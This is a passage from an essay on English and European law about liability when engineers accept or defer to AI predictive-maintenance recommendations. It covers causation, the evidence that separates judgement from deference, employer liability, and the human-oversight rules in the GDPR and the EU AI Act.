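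A can even be liable where B is not. Berz notes, citing *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), that the law holds a defendant to any relevant knowledge he has beyond the ordinary. Suppose that competent engineers do not usually read the oil reports, and that this report showed a sharp rise in metal. B, who never opened it, has met the ordinary standard, but A, who read it and accepted the recommendation anyway, has to justify ignoring what he knew. Not looking protects B only if the check was optional. If a competent engineer would have read the report, B is in breach as well.

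Independent judgement is riskiest when an engineer uses it to reject an alarm. Berz argues that a doctor who departs from a properly endorsed and understandable system should be able to give reasons based on evidence, not "mere unease". The gearbox figures support this, since overruling an alarm took much stronger evidence than overruling an all-clear. A hunch is therefore a poor reason to ignore an alarm, though it can be a good reason to spend five minutes checking an all-clear.

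### Two cases on relying on something else

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor looking after a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. Its sensor therefore gave oxygen readings that were too low, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The junior doctor had asked a registrar, a more senior doctor, to check an X-ray of the catheter's position, but the registrar missed the mistake. In 1986, the Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met the standard of care by asking for help, but that the registrar had been negligent.

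The junior doctor relied on someone else's judgement only after recognising the limits of his own and asking a better-qualified person to look at the evidence. An engineer who sends a puzzling spectrum to a vibration specialist does much the same and should have a similar defence if the specialist gets it wrong, but B asked nobody. The case also shows the risk of trusting instruments, since everyone who trusted the oxygen reading relied on a sensor in the wrong place.

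In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered the professional duties of lawyers who use software. It was not deciding a claim for compensation. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence lessons from Ayinde* reports that a legal team challenging a council's housing decision cited five cases that did not exist, and attributes these citations to generative AI. The court criticised the lawyers for failing to verify their material. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* quotes Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the judges, as saying that using AI requires "an appropriate degree of oversight".

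In a similar example, the taskforce concludes that a barrister who leaves invented authorities in a submission has breached his duty of care, according to *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026). That conclusion is easy to accept because a lawyer can find out for certain in a few minutes whether a case exists, and no competent lawyer would skip that check. An engineer can't look up how long a gearbox will last. The analogy therefore supports a duty to make quick, worthwhile checks, but doesn't establish which checks those are for a gearbox.

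### Would the check have prevented the injury?

Even if B was in breach, he has a good defence on the original facts. The sidebands and the oil were both steady, so he would have accepted the recommendation even after a proper check, and the accident would still have happened. His failure to check was therefore not a but-for cause of the injury, and he is not liable to the worker.

We know this only because the example has a second version, in which A made the checks. In a real case, nobody may have made them, and the court has to work out what a competent engineer would have found. It may be able to reconstruct some of the evidence, but not how the gearbox sounded nine days before it broke. An expert can plot the spectrum from stored vibration data, and the laboratory may still have the oil sample. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also expects experts to run experiments and simulations.

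Suppose the court has only general figures for how often listening reveals a fault. In the earlier calculation, 60% of failing gearboxes made a grinding noise, so an engineer who listened would have caught 12 of the 20 faults that the system missed. The worker has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that B's carelessness more likely than not caused his harm. At 60%, he can prove this, and he recovers his damages in full rather than 60% of them. If listening would have caught only 40% of the missed faults, he ordinarily recovers nothing from B, however careless B was.

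The House of Lords applied this rule in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A boy had injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital negligently failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of full damages for the lost 25% chance. The Lords overturned the award. Some US states do compensate patients for a lost chance, but their courts have mostly limited this to medical cases.

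The rule gives clear answers, but it can be a poor deterrent. If a particular check would catch 40% of missed faults, engineers who routinely skip it will let many preventable injuries happen and may never have to pay damages for any of them. If it would catch 60%, they pay for all the injuries, including those the check would not have prevented.

The relevant percentage is the share of failing gearboxes that grind among those the system has cleared. An expert might tell the court that 60% of all failing gearboxes grind, but if the system already catches most of the noisy faults, the share among cleared gearboxes might be only 15%, as in the earlier calculation, and the worker's claim would fail. Evidence about the particular gearbox is better still. Wreckage that showed months of wear would make it more likely that there had been something to hear, while a sudden break in undamaged metal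 would make it less likely. The dispute about the origin of the crack in G-REDL's gear mattered for the same reason.

B might also say that he would have accepted the recommendation even if he had heard grinding. *Bolitho* largely rules out this defence. In that case, a doctor negligently failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, but said she would not have intubated him even if she had come. The House of Lords held that her answer would not help the defendant if failing to intubate would itself have been negligent. The claim failed because expert opinion supported not intubating and the court found that opinion defensible. B's argument would therefore work only if a competent engineer could have heard the noise and reasonably left the conveyor running. That would be hard to argue, because the noise raised the expected loss to more than three times the cost of an inspection.

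The worker's case may be easier if evidence is missing because of B's own omission. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out required noise assessments. Berz reports that the court therefore viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and was sceptical of the employer's. If the plant's procedures required B to record the gearbox's sound or temperature and B did not, a judge might treat the worker's evidence similarly. That could decide a close case, but the burden of proof stays with the worker, so the claim would probably still fail if the check would rarely have worked.

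### Other approaches to causation

The taskforce's statement also considers two exceptions to but-for causation, one of which is material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies where several parties' breaches of duty each contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. Suppose that three maintenance crews carelessly let grit into the gearbox, and that grit from any two of them would have destroyed it. Each crew could correctly say that the gearbox would have failed even without its grit, but the doctrine would still allow the worker to recover damages from them.

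The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this approach should not apply to harm caused by AI. But it is unlikely to help the worker against B, because B's breach was his failure to check. If a check would have changed nothing, that failure did not contribute to the damage. If nobody knows what a check would have changed, the worker can show only that B increased the risk.

Proof of increased risk was enough in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the other exception the taskforce discusses. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not identify which exposure had caused the cancer. The taskforce thinks courts could extend this approach to AI, but Berz notes that in 2012 the Supreme Court described it as narrowly confined and declined to relax the rules of proof more broadly. Missing evidence because an engineer did not listen to a gearbox is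 a much more ordinary problem than the scientific uncertainty in *Fairchild*. The House of Lords also refused in *Wilsher* (1988) to let the claimant succeed by proving only an increased risk. Too much oxygen was one of several possible causes of the baby's loss of sight, and the Lords ordered a new trial on causation.

Even if the worker proves his case, contributory negligence may reduce his damages. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of a person who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. Similarly, a worker who climbed over a barrier to reach the conveyor, knowing that the gearbox was worn, might lose part of his damages. If he was standing at his normal post and had never heard of the recommendation, there is no ground for a reduction. The doctrine may matter more when the employer sues the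 supplier for the cost of the gearbox. A&O Shearman says that a reduction is more likely in commercial cases, for instance if a user ignored instructions or did not step in when errors first appeared. B's failure to check could therefore reduce his employer's damages, even though the worker cannot recover from B.

### Errors that a user cannot foresee

Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that systems like this one strain negligence law. He is writing about American law and AI that makes recommendations to people. Negligence law holds people liable only for harm they could have prevented by taking more care. Many decision aids are useful because they find patterns that people cannot recognise, so the user often cannot tell when a recommendation is wrong. Selbst concludes that the resulting harm is, for practical purposes, unforeseeable to the user. AI may reduce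 the total number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to recover damages in negligence.

Selbst does not think the law should simply make the manufacturer liable, because a professional could then escape his own duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". He wants the law at least to require systems that users can interpret.

The best reply is Berz's argument that the law requires someone to foresee only the kind of error, such as a wrong diagnosis or a technical failure, rather than the exact error. She cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which allowed a claimant to recover damages for a foreseeable kind of injury even though it came about in an unexpected way. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds similar views in the work of Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil. Abungu goes further and argues that developers choose to make their systems opaque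 and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. His proposals concern developers of highly autonomous agents, so they do not directly apply to an engineer who has the final say.

The reply is convincing about foreseeability. Every maintenance engineer knows that a monitoring system can miss a fault and that a broken gearbox can injure someone, even if he doesn't know why the model failed this time. But the reply does not fully answer Selbst, because the worker also has to show what a careful engineer would have done differently. An engineer who knows that 20 of 9,330 all-clears are wrong still doesn't know which 20. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had struck a woman outside the ground, and Berz quotes the House of Lords as saying that a "remote possibility" of injury is not enough. A reasonable person may accept a small risk if removing it would mean giving up something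 useful.

How far Selbst is right therefore depends on what the engineer can check for himself. If listening would reveal 12 of the 20 faults the system missed, an engineer who does not listen may be liable for those 12. In the other eight cases, he could have listened carefully and still accepted the recommendation, so he was not careless and the worker has no negligence claim against him. If the system already picks up most of the noisy faults, listening would reveal only three of the 20 it misses, leaving 17 cases without a claim against the engineer.

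Improving the system can make this problem worse. If a supplier adds a microphone and an oil sensor, there should be fewer failures, but the engineer's best evidence will no longer be independent of the system. A larger share of the remaining failures will then involve no negligent engineer, and the injured workers will have to claim against the employer, under its non-delegable duty, or against the supplier.

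## How can an investigator tell judgement from deference?

A court can decide a negligence claim without learning why the engineer agreed with the system, but it does need to know what he checked. An employer considering disciplinary action, or an accident investigator deciding what to recommend, may also want to know whether he weighed the advice or accepted it because the system gave it. The maintenance software may hold nothing but the word "accepted", so the investigator has to look elsewhere. Six questions can guide the search:

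1. Did the engineer have information the system lacked?
2. Did he have the competence, time and authority to reject the advice?
3. What did he look at, and for how long?
4. What reasons did he record before the failure?
5. How often had he overridden the system, and with what results?
6. Would he have acted differently if the system had given the opposite advice?

An investigator first establishes whether the engineer had information to weigh against the recommendation and the authority to refuse it. An engineer who lacked either could not have exercised independent judgement, however long he studied the recommendation.

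### What he knew and what he could do

The investigator can start with a list of the data the system receives, which the supplier should be able to provide. He then compares it with the other information that existed that day, such as shift logs, operators' complaints and messages from the workshop. For the conveyor's gearbox, the important item is the oil report.

An investigator can easily read too much into such a list. The engineer may not have read a report in his inbox, and a mail server can show at most that he opened it. The extra information may also repeat what the sensors had already picked up, in which case he had little reason to change his mind. Even without outside information, an engineer can use his judgement by checking the system's analysis of its own data, as Engineer A did when he opened the vibration spectrum.

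Training records, rosters and written procedures show the competence, time and authority an engineer was supposed to have, which may differ from what he had. He may have written authority to stop the conveyor but know that his manager reprimanded the last person who did so, so messages about earlier stoppages are better evidence than his job description. A training certificate shows that he attended a course. To find out whether he can read a spectrum, the investigator could give him old spectra from machines whose later history is known, without telling him that history. A good score would show that he was able to judge this gearbox, though not that he did so. If he receives 60 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, he has an average of eight minutes for each, provided he does nothing else.

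Some engineers accept a recommendation because they lack the authority to reject it, not because they defer to the system. Suppose an engineer read the oil report, thought the gearbox should stop, and clicked "accept" because the shift manager had refused to halt the line. He weighed the evidence and disagreed with the system, but could not act on his view. The software records the same click as it would if he had deferred, so only messages or colleagues' accounts can reveal what happened. The investigator should then examine the manager's decision.

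### What he looked at and what he wrote

Access logs show which pages the engineer opened, when, and for how long. If he had the recommendation open for 20 seconds and opened nothing else that day, he did not read an oil report that takes two minutes to read at that terminal. But he may have read it the previous afternoon or on a colleague's screen, or he may have walked past the conveyor and noticed that it sounded normal. A long visit doesn't prove that he read the page either, because it can stay open while he answers the telephone. The investigator should check the logs for the previous several days and ask where else the engineer had been.

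The investigator should also compare Engineer B's 20 seconds with the usual time at the plant. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, observe that people routinely trade thoroughness against efficiency, and that these adjustments are mostly useful. If every engineer at the plant clears a recommendation in under half a minute, Engineer B's speed is stronger evidence of the plant's normal practice than of anything particular to him.

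Reasons written before the failure are the best evidence, because the engineer could not have shaped them to fit the outcome. The investigator needs to confirm the date and check that nobody has edited the text. An engineer could write "checked, all fine" without examining the machine or its data, so the investigator should then look for details that only an examination would reveal, such as the metal content of the oil or the height of a sideband compared with last month.

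Better records of the system would help with this comparison. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effects. With such a chain, a plant could prove what was on the engineer's screen when he clicked, but it would still have to infer what he thought of it.

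There are two good objections to relying on written reasons. First, people can write them to impress. If an employer disciplines engineers who leave no notes, they will write notes, but a compulsory "reasons" box may soon contain the same sentence every time. Second, experts often judge without writing anything down. A mechanic with 20 years' experience may notice that a gearbox sounds right without putting it into words. A missing note is therefore weak evidence of deference unless the plant required one or this engineer usually wrote them. A specific note is much stronger evidence of judgement, provided its details match the laboratory's report and the stored vibration data.

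### Overrides and their results

A manager cannot tell from a high acceptance rate alone whether an engineer is deferring. In the gearbox example, a careful engineer who listened to every cleared gearbox and inspected those that were grinding would override about 3% of all-clears and accept the other 97%. If the system already caught most of the noisy faults, he could listen to every cleared gearbox and rightly accept every all-clear. The responsibility measure that Douer and Meyer propose has the same weakness.

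Small samples make the override rate even harder to interpret. Even when grinding is a good reason to inspect, an engineer who listens to 60 cleared gearboxes has about a 15% chance of hearing none that grind. For 100 gearboxes, the chance is about 4%. Having no overrides starts to look suspicious only after about 100 comparable recommendations, and only if the investigator knows how often good reasons to override arise.

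The results of past overrides can be just as misleading. The careful engineer finds nothing in about 96% of his inspections, which looks like a poor record even though the inspections are worthwhile. If he had made only 30, he would have a 28% chance of finding no faults at all. A high override rate doesn't prove judgement either, since an engineer can dismiss alarms as unthinkingly as he accepts all-clears. The investigator needs to know what prompted each override, which again means checking the logs and notes.

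### If the advice or the evidence had been different

Asking what an engineer would have done if given the opposite advice is a poor test of deference. If the system had flagged the gearbox, A and B would probably both have inspected it, as any sensible engineer would. This shows that the advice influenced them, as it is meant to, but not that they deferred to it. The answer is more informative if the engineer would have kept the conveyor running despite an alarm, because he was then not deferring, though he may have been reckless.

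A better test is whether the engineer would have accepted the same recommendation if the evidence had been different. If the metal content of the oil had doubled and the system had still estimated 30 days, A would have had a reason to stop, while B, who never opened the report, would have accepted the estimate as before.

Interviews are weak evidence of whether an engineer used his own judgement, since almost anyone will say after an accident that he would have acted on a bad oil report. It is better to search past cases for times when the system gave an all-clear but the oil, the noise or an operator's complaint pointed to a fault. An engineer who repeatedly accepted those all-clears was probably deferring. If he once stopped a machine because of its oil, he was at least reading some of the reports. A well-run plant may have few such cases, and the investigator may have to leave the question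 open.

### Identical designs with different files

Structural engineers have a similar problem with records. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines two identical sets of steel connections for a mid-rise building. Machine learning predicted the loads that both sets would have to bear.

In what Naser calls "service posture", the engineer uses the model as a preliminary sizing tool. He checks its output by hand and sets conservative limits where an exact calculation is impractical. In his file, he records which grades of steel and types of connection the model covers and justifies every override. Another competent engineer could reproduce the design from the file without the model.

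In "product posture", the engineer enters the building's loads and geometry into a vendor's web portal and copies the results into the construction documents. His file contains screenshots, a few random spot checks, the vendor's disclaimers and its claim of 95% reliability.

Naser argues that a court would judge the service-posture engineer by the ordinary standard of professional negligence. In the product-posture case, he thinks claimants could also present the design as a defective product, for which they would not have to prove negligence. He thinks accusations of "plan stamping" (putting a professional seal on work that the engineer neither did nor supervised) would be more credible in that case too. Naser cites no case or statute for either claim.

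The plan-stamping argument is more convincing because it concerns what the engineer did, and a file that holds little except the vendor's output is good evidence that he did very little. The product-liability argument is harder to accept because it depends on whether someone supplied a defective product. The steel and the design are the same in both versions, and the engineer's notes are a weak reason to treat one design as a product and the other as a service. Naser's wording is cautious, and he may be right that claimants would try the argument, but it would not necessarily succeed against the engineer.

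The experiment also changes two things at once. Naser presents it as a comparison of documentation, but the service-posture engineer did hand calculations that the other did not. To isolate the effect of the paperwork, we would have to compare an engineer who did all the calculations and threw them away with one who did none and invented them. Only the first would have exercised judgement, despite having an empty file.

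Naser's idea that a colleague should be able to reproduce the work from the file is too strict for maintenance, because nobody can derive a 30-day life estimate by hand. But it is still useful, because a colleague could use A's notes to repeat the sideband comparison, look up the same oil report and see why A thought the wear was stable.

### An analogy from data protection

Data protection lawyers have spent years on the similar problem of telling when a nominally human decision is in effect automated. Their rules concern decisions about people, such as refusing someone credit. They do not cover decisions about a gearbox or give the injured worker a claim, so they serve here only as an analogy.

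Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave her the score but would not disclose how it had weighted the information used to calculate it, and said that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

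The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU was concerned that a narrower reading would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender generally would not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

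A supplier of maintenance software might likewise say that it only advises and the engineer decides, while the engineer cannot explain where the 30 days came from. But the court asked how far the outcome depended on the score, not whether anyone at the bank had thought about it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. If an investigator looked only at how far decisions depended on the system, A would look much like B, since careful engineers also accept nearly every all-clear from a reliable system.

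The British rules come closer to the engineer's case, because they look at what the human reviewer did. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new provisions replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, interprets the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the reviewer to:

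- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how he was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the human involvement is meaningful if a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

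A did much the same as that manager. B had the same chance to intervene before the conveyor carried on running, and may have had the training and authority to do so, but he reviewed nothing. The plant did give a human the chance to object. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case in which, according to the Dutch regulator, software deactivated drivers' accounts fully automatically. Uber has appealed.

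The ICO's list overlaps heavily with the questions about competence, authority and what the engineer looked at. The list is not yet settled guidance, since the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still describes the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The demand for a full review every time suits maintenance badly, because machines are not entitled to proper consideration in the way that loan applicants are.

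### Knowing that the gearbox failed

An investigator usually asks these questions after the machine has broken, and this can distort the answers. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of an earlier paper) found that people who knew how events had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts they thought were relevant. A slight rise in one sideband, which nobody would have mentioned on the day of the recommendation, can look like a clear warning once the gearbox has failed.

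Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They had 76 Stanford students listen to evidence about whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, when it was not in use, in case of a flood. One group had to decide in advance, and three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Another group heard parallel evidence as a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and a majority found the city negligent for not paying for an operator. In a further group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider how else events might have turned out, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the trial group that received no warning.

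The experiment had only about 25 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. But *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (Conklin, 2022) quotes an earlier paper's conclusion that the search for effective remedies had been "largely unsuccessful". Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias either, since *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased judges' findings.

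Peters, in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, distinguishes two biases that might mislead someone investigating B. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, so the investigator may overestimate what a proper check would have revealed. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. It could make B's 20 seconds look negligent to an investigator who would have called them efficient a week earlier.

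The failure is still some evidence of whether the engineer used independent judgement. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that people can rationally use an outcome to assess someone else's judgement. In the earlier example, 20 cleared gearboxes fail if nobody listens to them, and eight if engineers listen and inspect those that grind. A failure is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the engineer did not listen. An investigator who initially thought it equally likely that the engineer had or had not listened should now put the chance that he had not at about 71%.

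This is evidence, but it is fairly weak and depends on how reliably the check reveals faults. If listening would have revealed only three of the 20 faults, the figure falls to 54%. If there is reliable evidence that the engineer did listen, the failure is no longer relevant to whether they did.

### Safeguards for the review

Because warnings do so little, it is better not to tell some of the reviewers the outcome. The employer could send engineers at another plant the file as it stood when the engineer clicked "accept", mixed with files for gearboxes that kept running. The reviewers would say what they would have checked and whether they would have accepted the recommendation. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss an earlier proposal to keep juries from knowing the outcome while they decide on negligence, but doubt that a jury could remain completely unaware of the accident. An employer can hide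 the outcome more easily in an internal review by including the one failure among many uneventful cases.

Someone who knows about the failure still has to put the file together and may include the one page that now looks important. The plant should therefore decide in advance which documents go into every file. Even then, blind reviewers can judge only whether accepting the recommendation was reasonable and how much checking was normal, not what this engineer was thinking.

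Evidence of whether an engineer used his own judgement or deferred to the system is easier to collect before a failure. For machines that could injure someone, the software could record the engineer's own assessment before it displays the recommendation, as researchers do in two-stage experiments. Random audits of accepted recommendations that led to no failure would show how long colleagues normally take and what they usually open before accepting. After a failure, the employer should preserve the logs at once and interview the engineer before he learns what was found in the wreckage, since he is as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else.

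### Engineers A, B and C

Engineer A's case is easy to judge because he cited an oil report that the system lacked. The investigator can check the metal content against the laboratory's copy, the access log to confirm that A compared the two months' spectra, and the date of his note to confirm that he wrote it before the failure. A exercised independent judgement, even though he agreed with the system and his override rate may be close to zero.

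The example stipulates that Engineer B looked only at the recommendation, but an investigator would have only the 20 seconds in the log and the missing note, and would have to ask B what he knew about the gearbox that day. If B said he had listened to it on his way in, the investigator could check whether he had been near the conveyor. Without such support for B's account, deference is by far the most likely explanation. Whether B had time to do better is a separate question, which affects how much he is at fault.

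Suppose a third engineer, C, accepted the same recommendation and left a full page of reasons. He wrote that the vibration had been steady for two weeks, the wear was at an early stage, and the gearbox could safely run for another 30 days. All of this appeared in the system's explanation in almost the same words. According to the access log, C opened neither the spectrum nor the oil report.

Copying does not by itself prove deference, as a Canadian case shows. In *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), a trial judge had found a hospital and several of its staff liable for a baby's brain damage. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that he copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment, largely from the claimants' submissions. An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court disagreed. *Are Judges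 Allowed to Plagarize?* (2013) explains that, under the ruling, an appeal court should set aside such a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. According to the University of Hong Kong, this judge had rejected some of the claimants' submissions and reached some conclusions in his own words.

The investigator can look for similar signs in C's note, such as a point where he disagreed with the system or a fact he added, but there are none. The judge had also heard the hospital's side of the case in a 30-day trial, whereas C had seen only the system's account. C's note is as long as A's, but he did no more checking than B, and the note could mislead a colleague into thinking someone had examined the gearbox.

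The access log matters more than the fact that C copied the system's text. If it showed that he had spent ten minutes on the spectrum before pasting the text, he might have tested the system's reasons, found them correct and copied them to save typing. The investigator could then ask him which sidebands he had compared and check his answer against the stored data.

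## What does the employer answer for?

An employer may have to compensate the injured worker whether its engineer examined the evidence, as A did, or just clicked "accept", as B did. Under English law, the worker can claim that the employer is vicariously liable for the engineer's negligence, that it was itself negligent in choosing or running the predictive-maintenance system, or that it breached a non-delegable duty, such as the duty to provide a safe system of work.

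### Vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work. Accepting recommendations is part of B's job, so his employer could hardly deny the connection. But the worker must first prove that B was negligent and that this caused the injury. If a proper check would have found nothing, as in the original example, this claim against the employer fails along with the claim against B.

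The worker cannot avoid the problem by blaming the software, since nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system. This could leave a gap as software takes over work that people used to do. If a technician employed to read vibration spectra carelessly missed a growing sideband, the employer would be vicariously liable. If software misses the same sideband, there may be no negligent employee, in which case the worker has to rely on the employer's own duties.

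### The employer's own negligence

The employer decided to use the system, chose which machines it would monitor and set the engineers' workload. A court can judge each decision by the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The barrister Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the inquiry to cover which AI the organisation deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

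In the conveyor case, a careful employer would have asked the supplier which faults the system can detect and how well it performs on gearboxes outside its training data. The employer could also have tested the system on recordings from its own past failures before relying on it. Clyde & Co advises healthcare defendants to preserve evidence of training, validation, warnings, the tool's limitations and the degree of human oversight, and a plant would need much the same evidence.

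The employer can also foresee the harm more easily than the engineer can. B could not have known that his gearbox was one of the 20 that the system wrongly cleared. The employer could expect a few cleared gearboxes to fail, even without knowing which ones, and could put a guard around every cleared gearbox that people work beside.

Causation may also be easier to prove against the employer. In a claim against B, the court asks what would have happened if he had checked. In a claim against the employer, it asks what would have happened if the employer had validated the system, fitted a guard or given B fewer machines. The worker can lose against B because the oil and the sidebands looked normal, and still win against his employer if a guard would have protected him.

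The employer might argue that the system's unpredictable output broke the chain of causation between the employer's carelessness and the injury. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts, even deliberate ones, do not usually break that chain. The taskforce seems to have had developers in mind, but the comparison suits employers at least as well, since anyone who uses a monitoring system should expect it to miss some faults.

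### Duties the employer cannot hand over

The House of Lords established the modern form of the employer's duty in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937). Haulage machinery had injured a miner as he left the pit after his shift. The owners argued that they had left the running of the mine to a qualified manager. The Lords held that the owners remained liable for failing to provide a safe system of work, no matter whom they had appointed to provide it.

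The taskforce applies this reasoning to AI with the example of an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has taken responsibility for providing. Maintenance is similarly integral to an employer's duty, because a system of work is not safe if nobody finds out that a machine is about to break.

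An employer can breach this duty without being careless itself, but not every failure is a breach. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, cite *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson that a contractor provided. Under *Woodland*, an organisation that outsources part of its duty is liable for the contractor's negligence, so somebody must still have been careless. In the taskforce's example, the developer was at fault.

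If the supplier carelessly trained the model on unsuitable data, the employer may therefore be liable for that carelessness. Liability is harder to decide when no reasonable supplier, employer or engineer would have caught the fault. A court could ask whether a human inspector who made the same mistake would have been negligent, and treat the system's error in the same way. But the NHS example does not settle whether a court should do this, and Mills & Reeve notes that the taskforce's consultation draft did not discuss non-delegable duties.

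English law faced a similar problem with defective tools. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a defective tool injured a maintenance fitter's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's hidden mistake, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed this in the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which makes an employer liable for a defect in equipment it provides if a third party's fault caused the defect. It is uncertain whether a monitoring service counts as "equipment".

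The worker can therefore often win without finding out what the engineer looked at. If he can show that the supplier was careless or that the gearbox needed a guard, A's notes and B's 20 seconds make no difference to his claim. He also has a practical reason to sue the employer rather than the engineer, because English employers must carry insurance against such claims and an engineer may have little money.

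### When the employer turns to the engineer

The engineer's conduct matters again if the employer has paid the worker and wants its money back. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurers paid the father's damages, then sued the son in the firm's name. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the son had broken his employment contract by failing to take reasonable care and had to reimburse the whole sum.

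Under *Lister*, A owes his employer nothing, because he was not careless. B owes something only if he was negligent and a proper check would have prevented the accident. An employer that was also at fault cannot expect to recover everything it paid in damages. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), the Court of Appeal refused to let a hospital board pass all its liability to an inexperienced doctor whom it had left without proper supervision. An employer that gave B 60 recommendations to clear in a shift would face a similar objection.

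The English rule does not distinguish a small lapse from a serious one. An engineer who read every report but carelessly misread one figure could owe as much as one who read none of them. In practice, British insurers responded to criticism of *Lister* by agreeing not to sue employees for injuring a colleague, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. B is therefore unlikely to have to repay the worker's damages. The agreement does not cover the broken gearbox or the lost production, though few employers would recover much of that cost from an engineer's salary.

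German labour law does grade the employee's share. Under a 1994 decision of the Federal Labour Court's Grand Senate, it depends mainly on how careless he was:

- For the slightest negligence, he pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, he and the employer share the loss. The court considers the size of the loss, the danger of the work, his pay and whether the employer could have insured against the risk.
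- For gross negligence, he usually pays everything, but the court can reduce the sum if it is out of proportion to his pay.
- If he caused the loss intentionally, he pays everything.

The court reasons that the employer organises the work and should bear part of its risk. In 2010, it considered the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who had tried to silence an alarm from an MRI scanner and pressed the button that shuts down the magnet. The repairs cost more than €30,000. The court thought her grossly negligent, but upheld an order that she pay only €3,840, a year's wages from the job.

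In Germany, these grades would matter less for the worker's injury than for the damage to the gearbox. Statutory accident insurance compensates an injured worker, who generally cannot sue his employer or a colleague unless they injured him intentionally. But the insurer can reclaim its costs from an employer or colleague who was grossly negligent.

Deferring to the system does not by itself put B in any of these grades. If all his colleagues accept recommendations in half a minute and their managers know it, his negligence is probably ordinary at most. If he had ignored repeated instructions to read the oil report for worn gearboxes, a court might call his negligence gross.

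The German approach suits this kind of work better. An engineer who handles 60 recommendations a shift decides on about 13,000 in a year of 220 shifts. Even a conscientious person will occasionally be careless over that many decisions, and a single lapse can cost more than the engineer will earn in a decade.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties before anything goes wrong, but it does not settle who compensates the worker. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU published a separate directive on AI liability and then dropped it, so compensation still depends largely on national law and EU product liability rules.

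Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It also explicitly requires the design to help them remain aware of automation bias.

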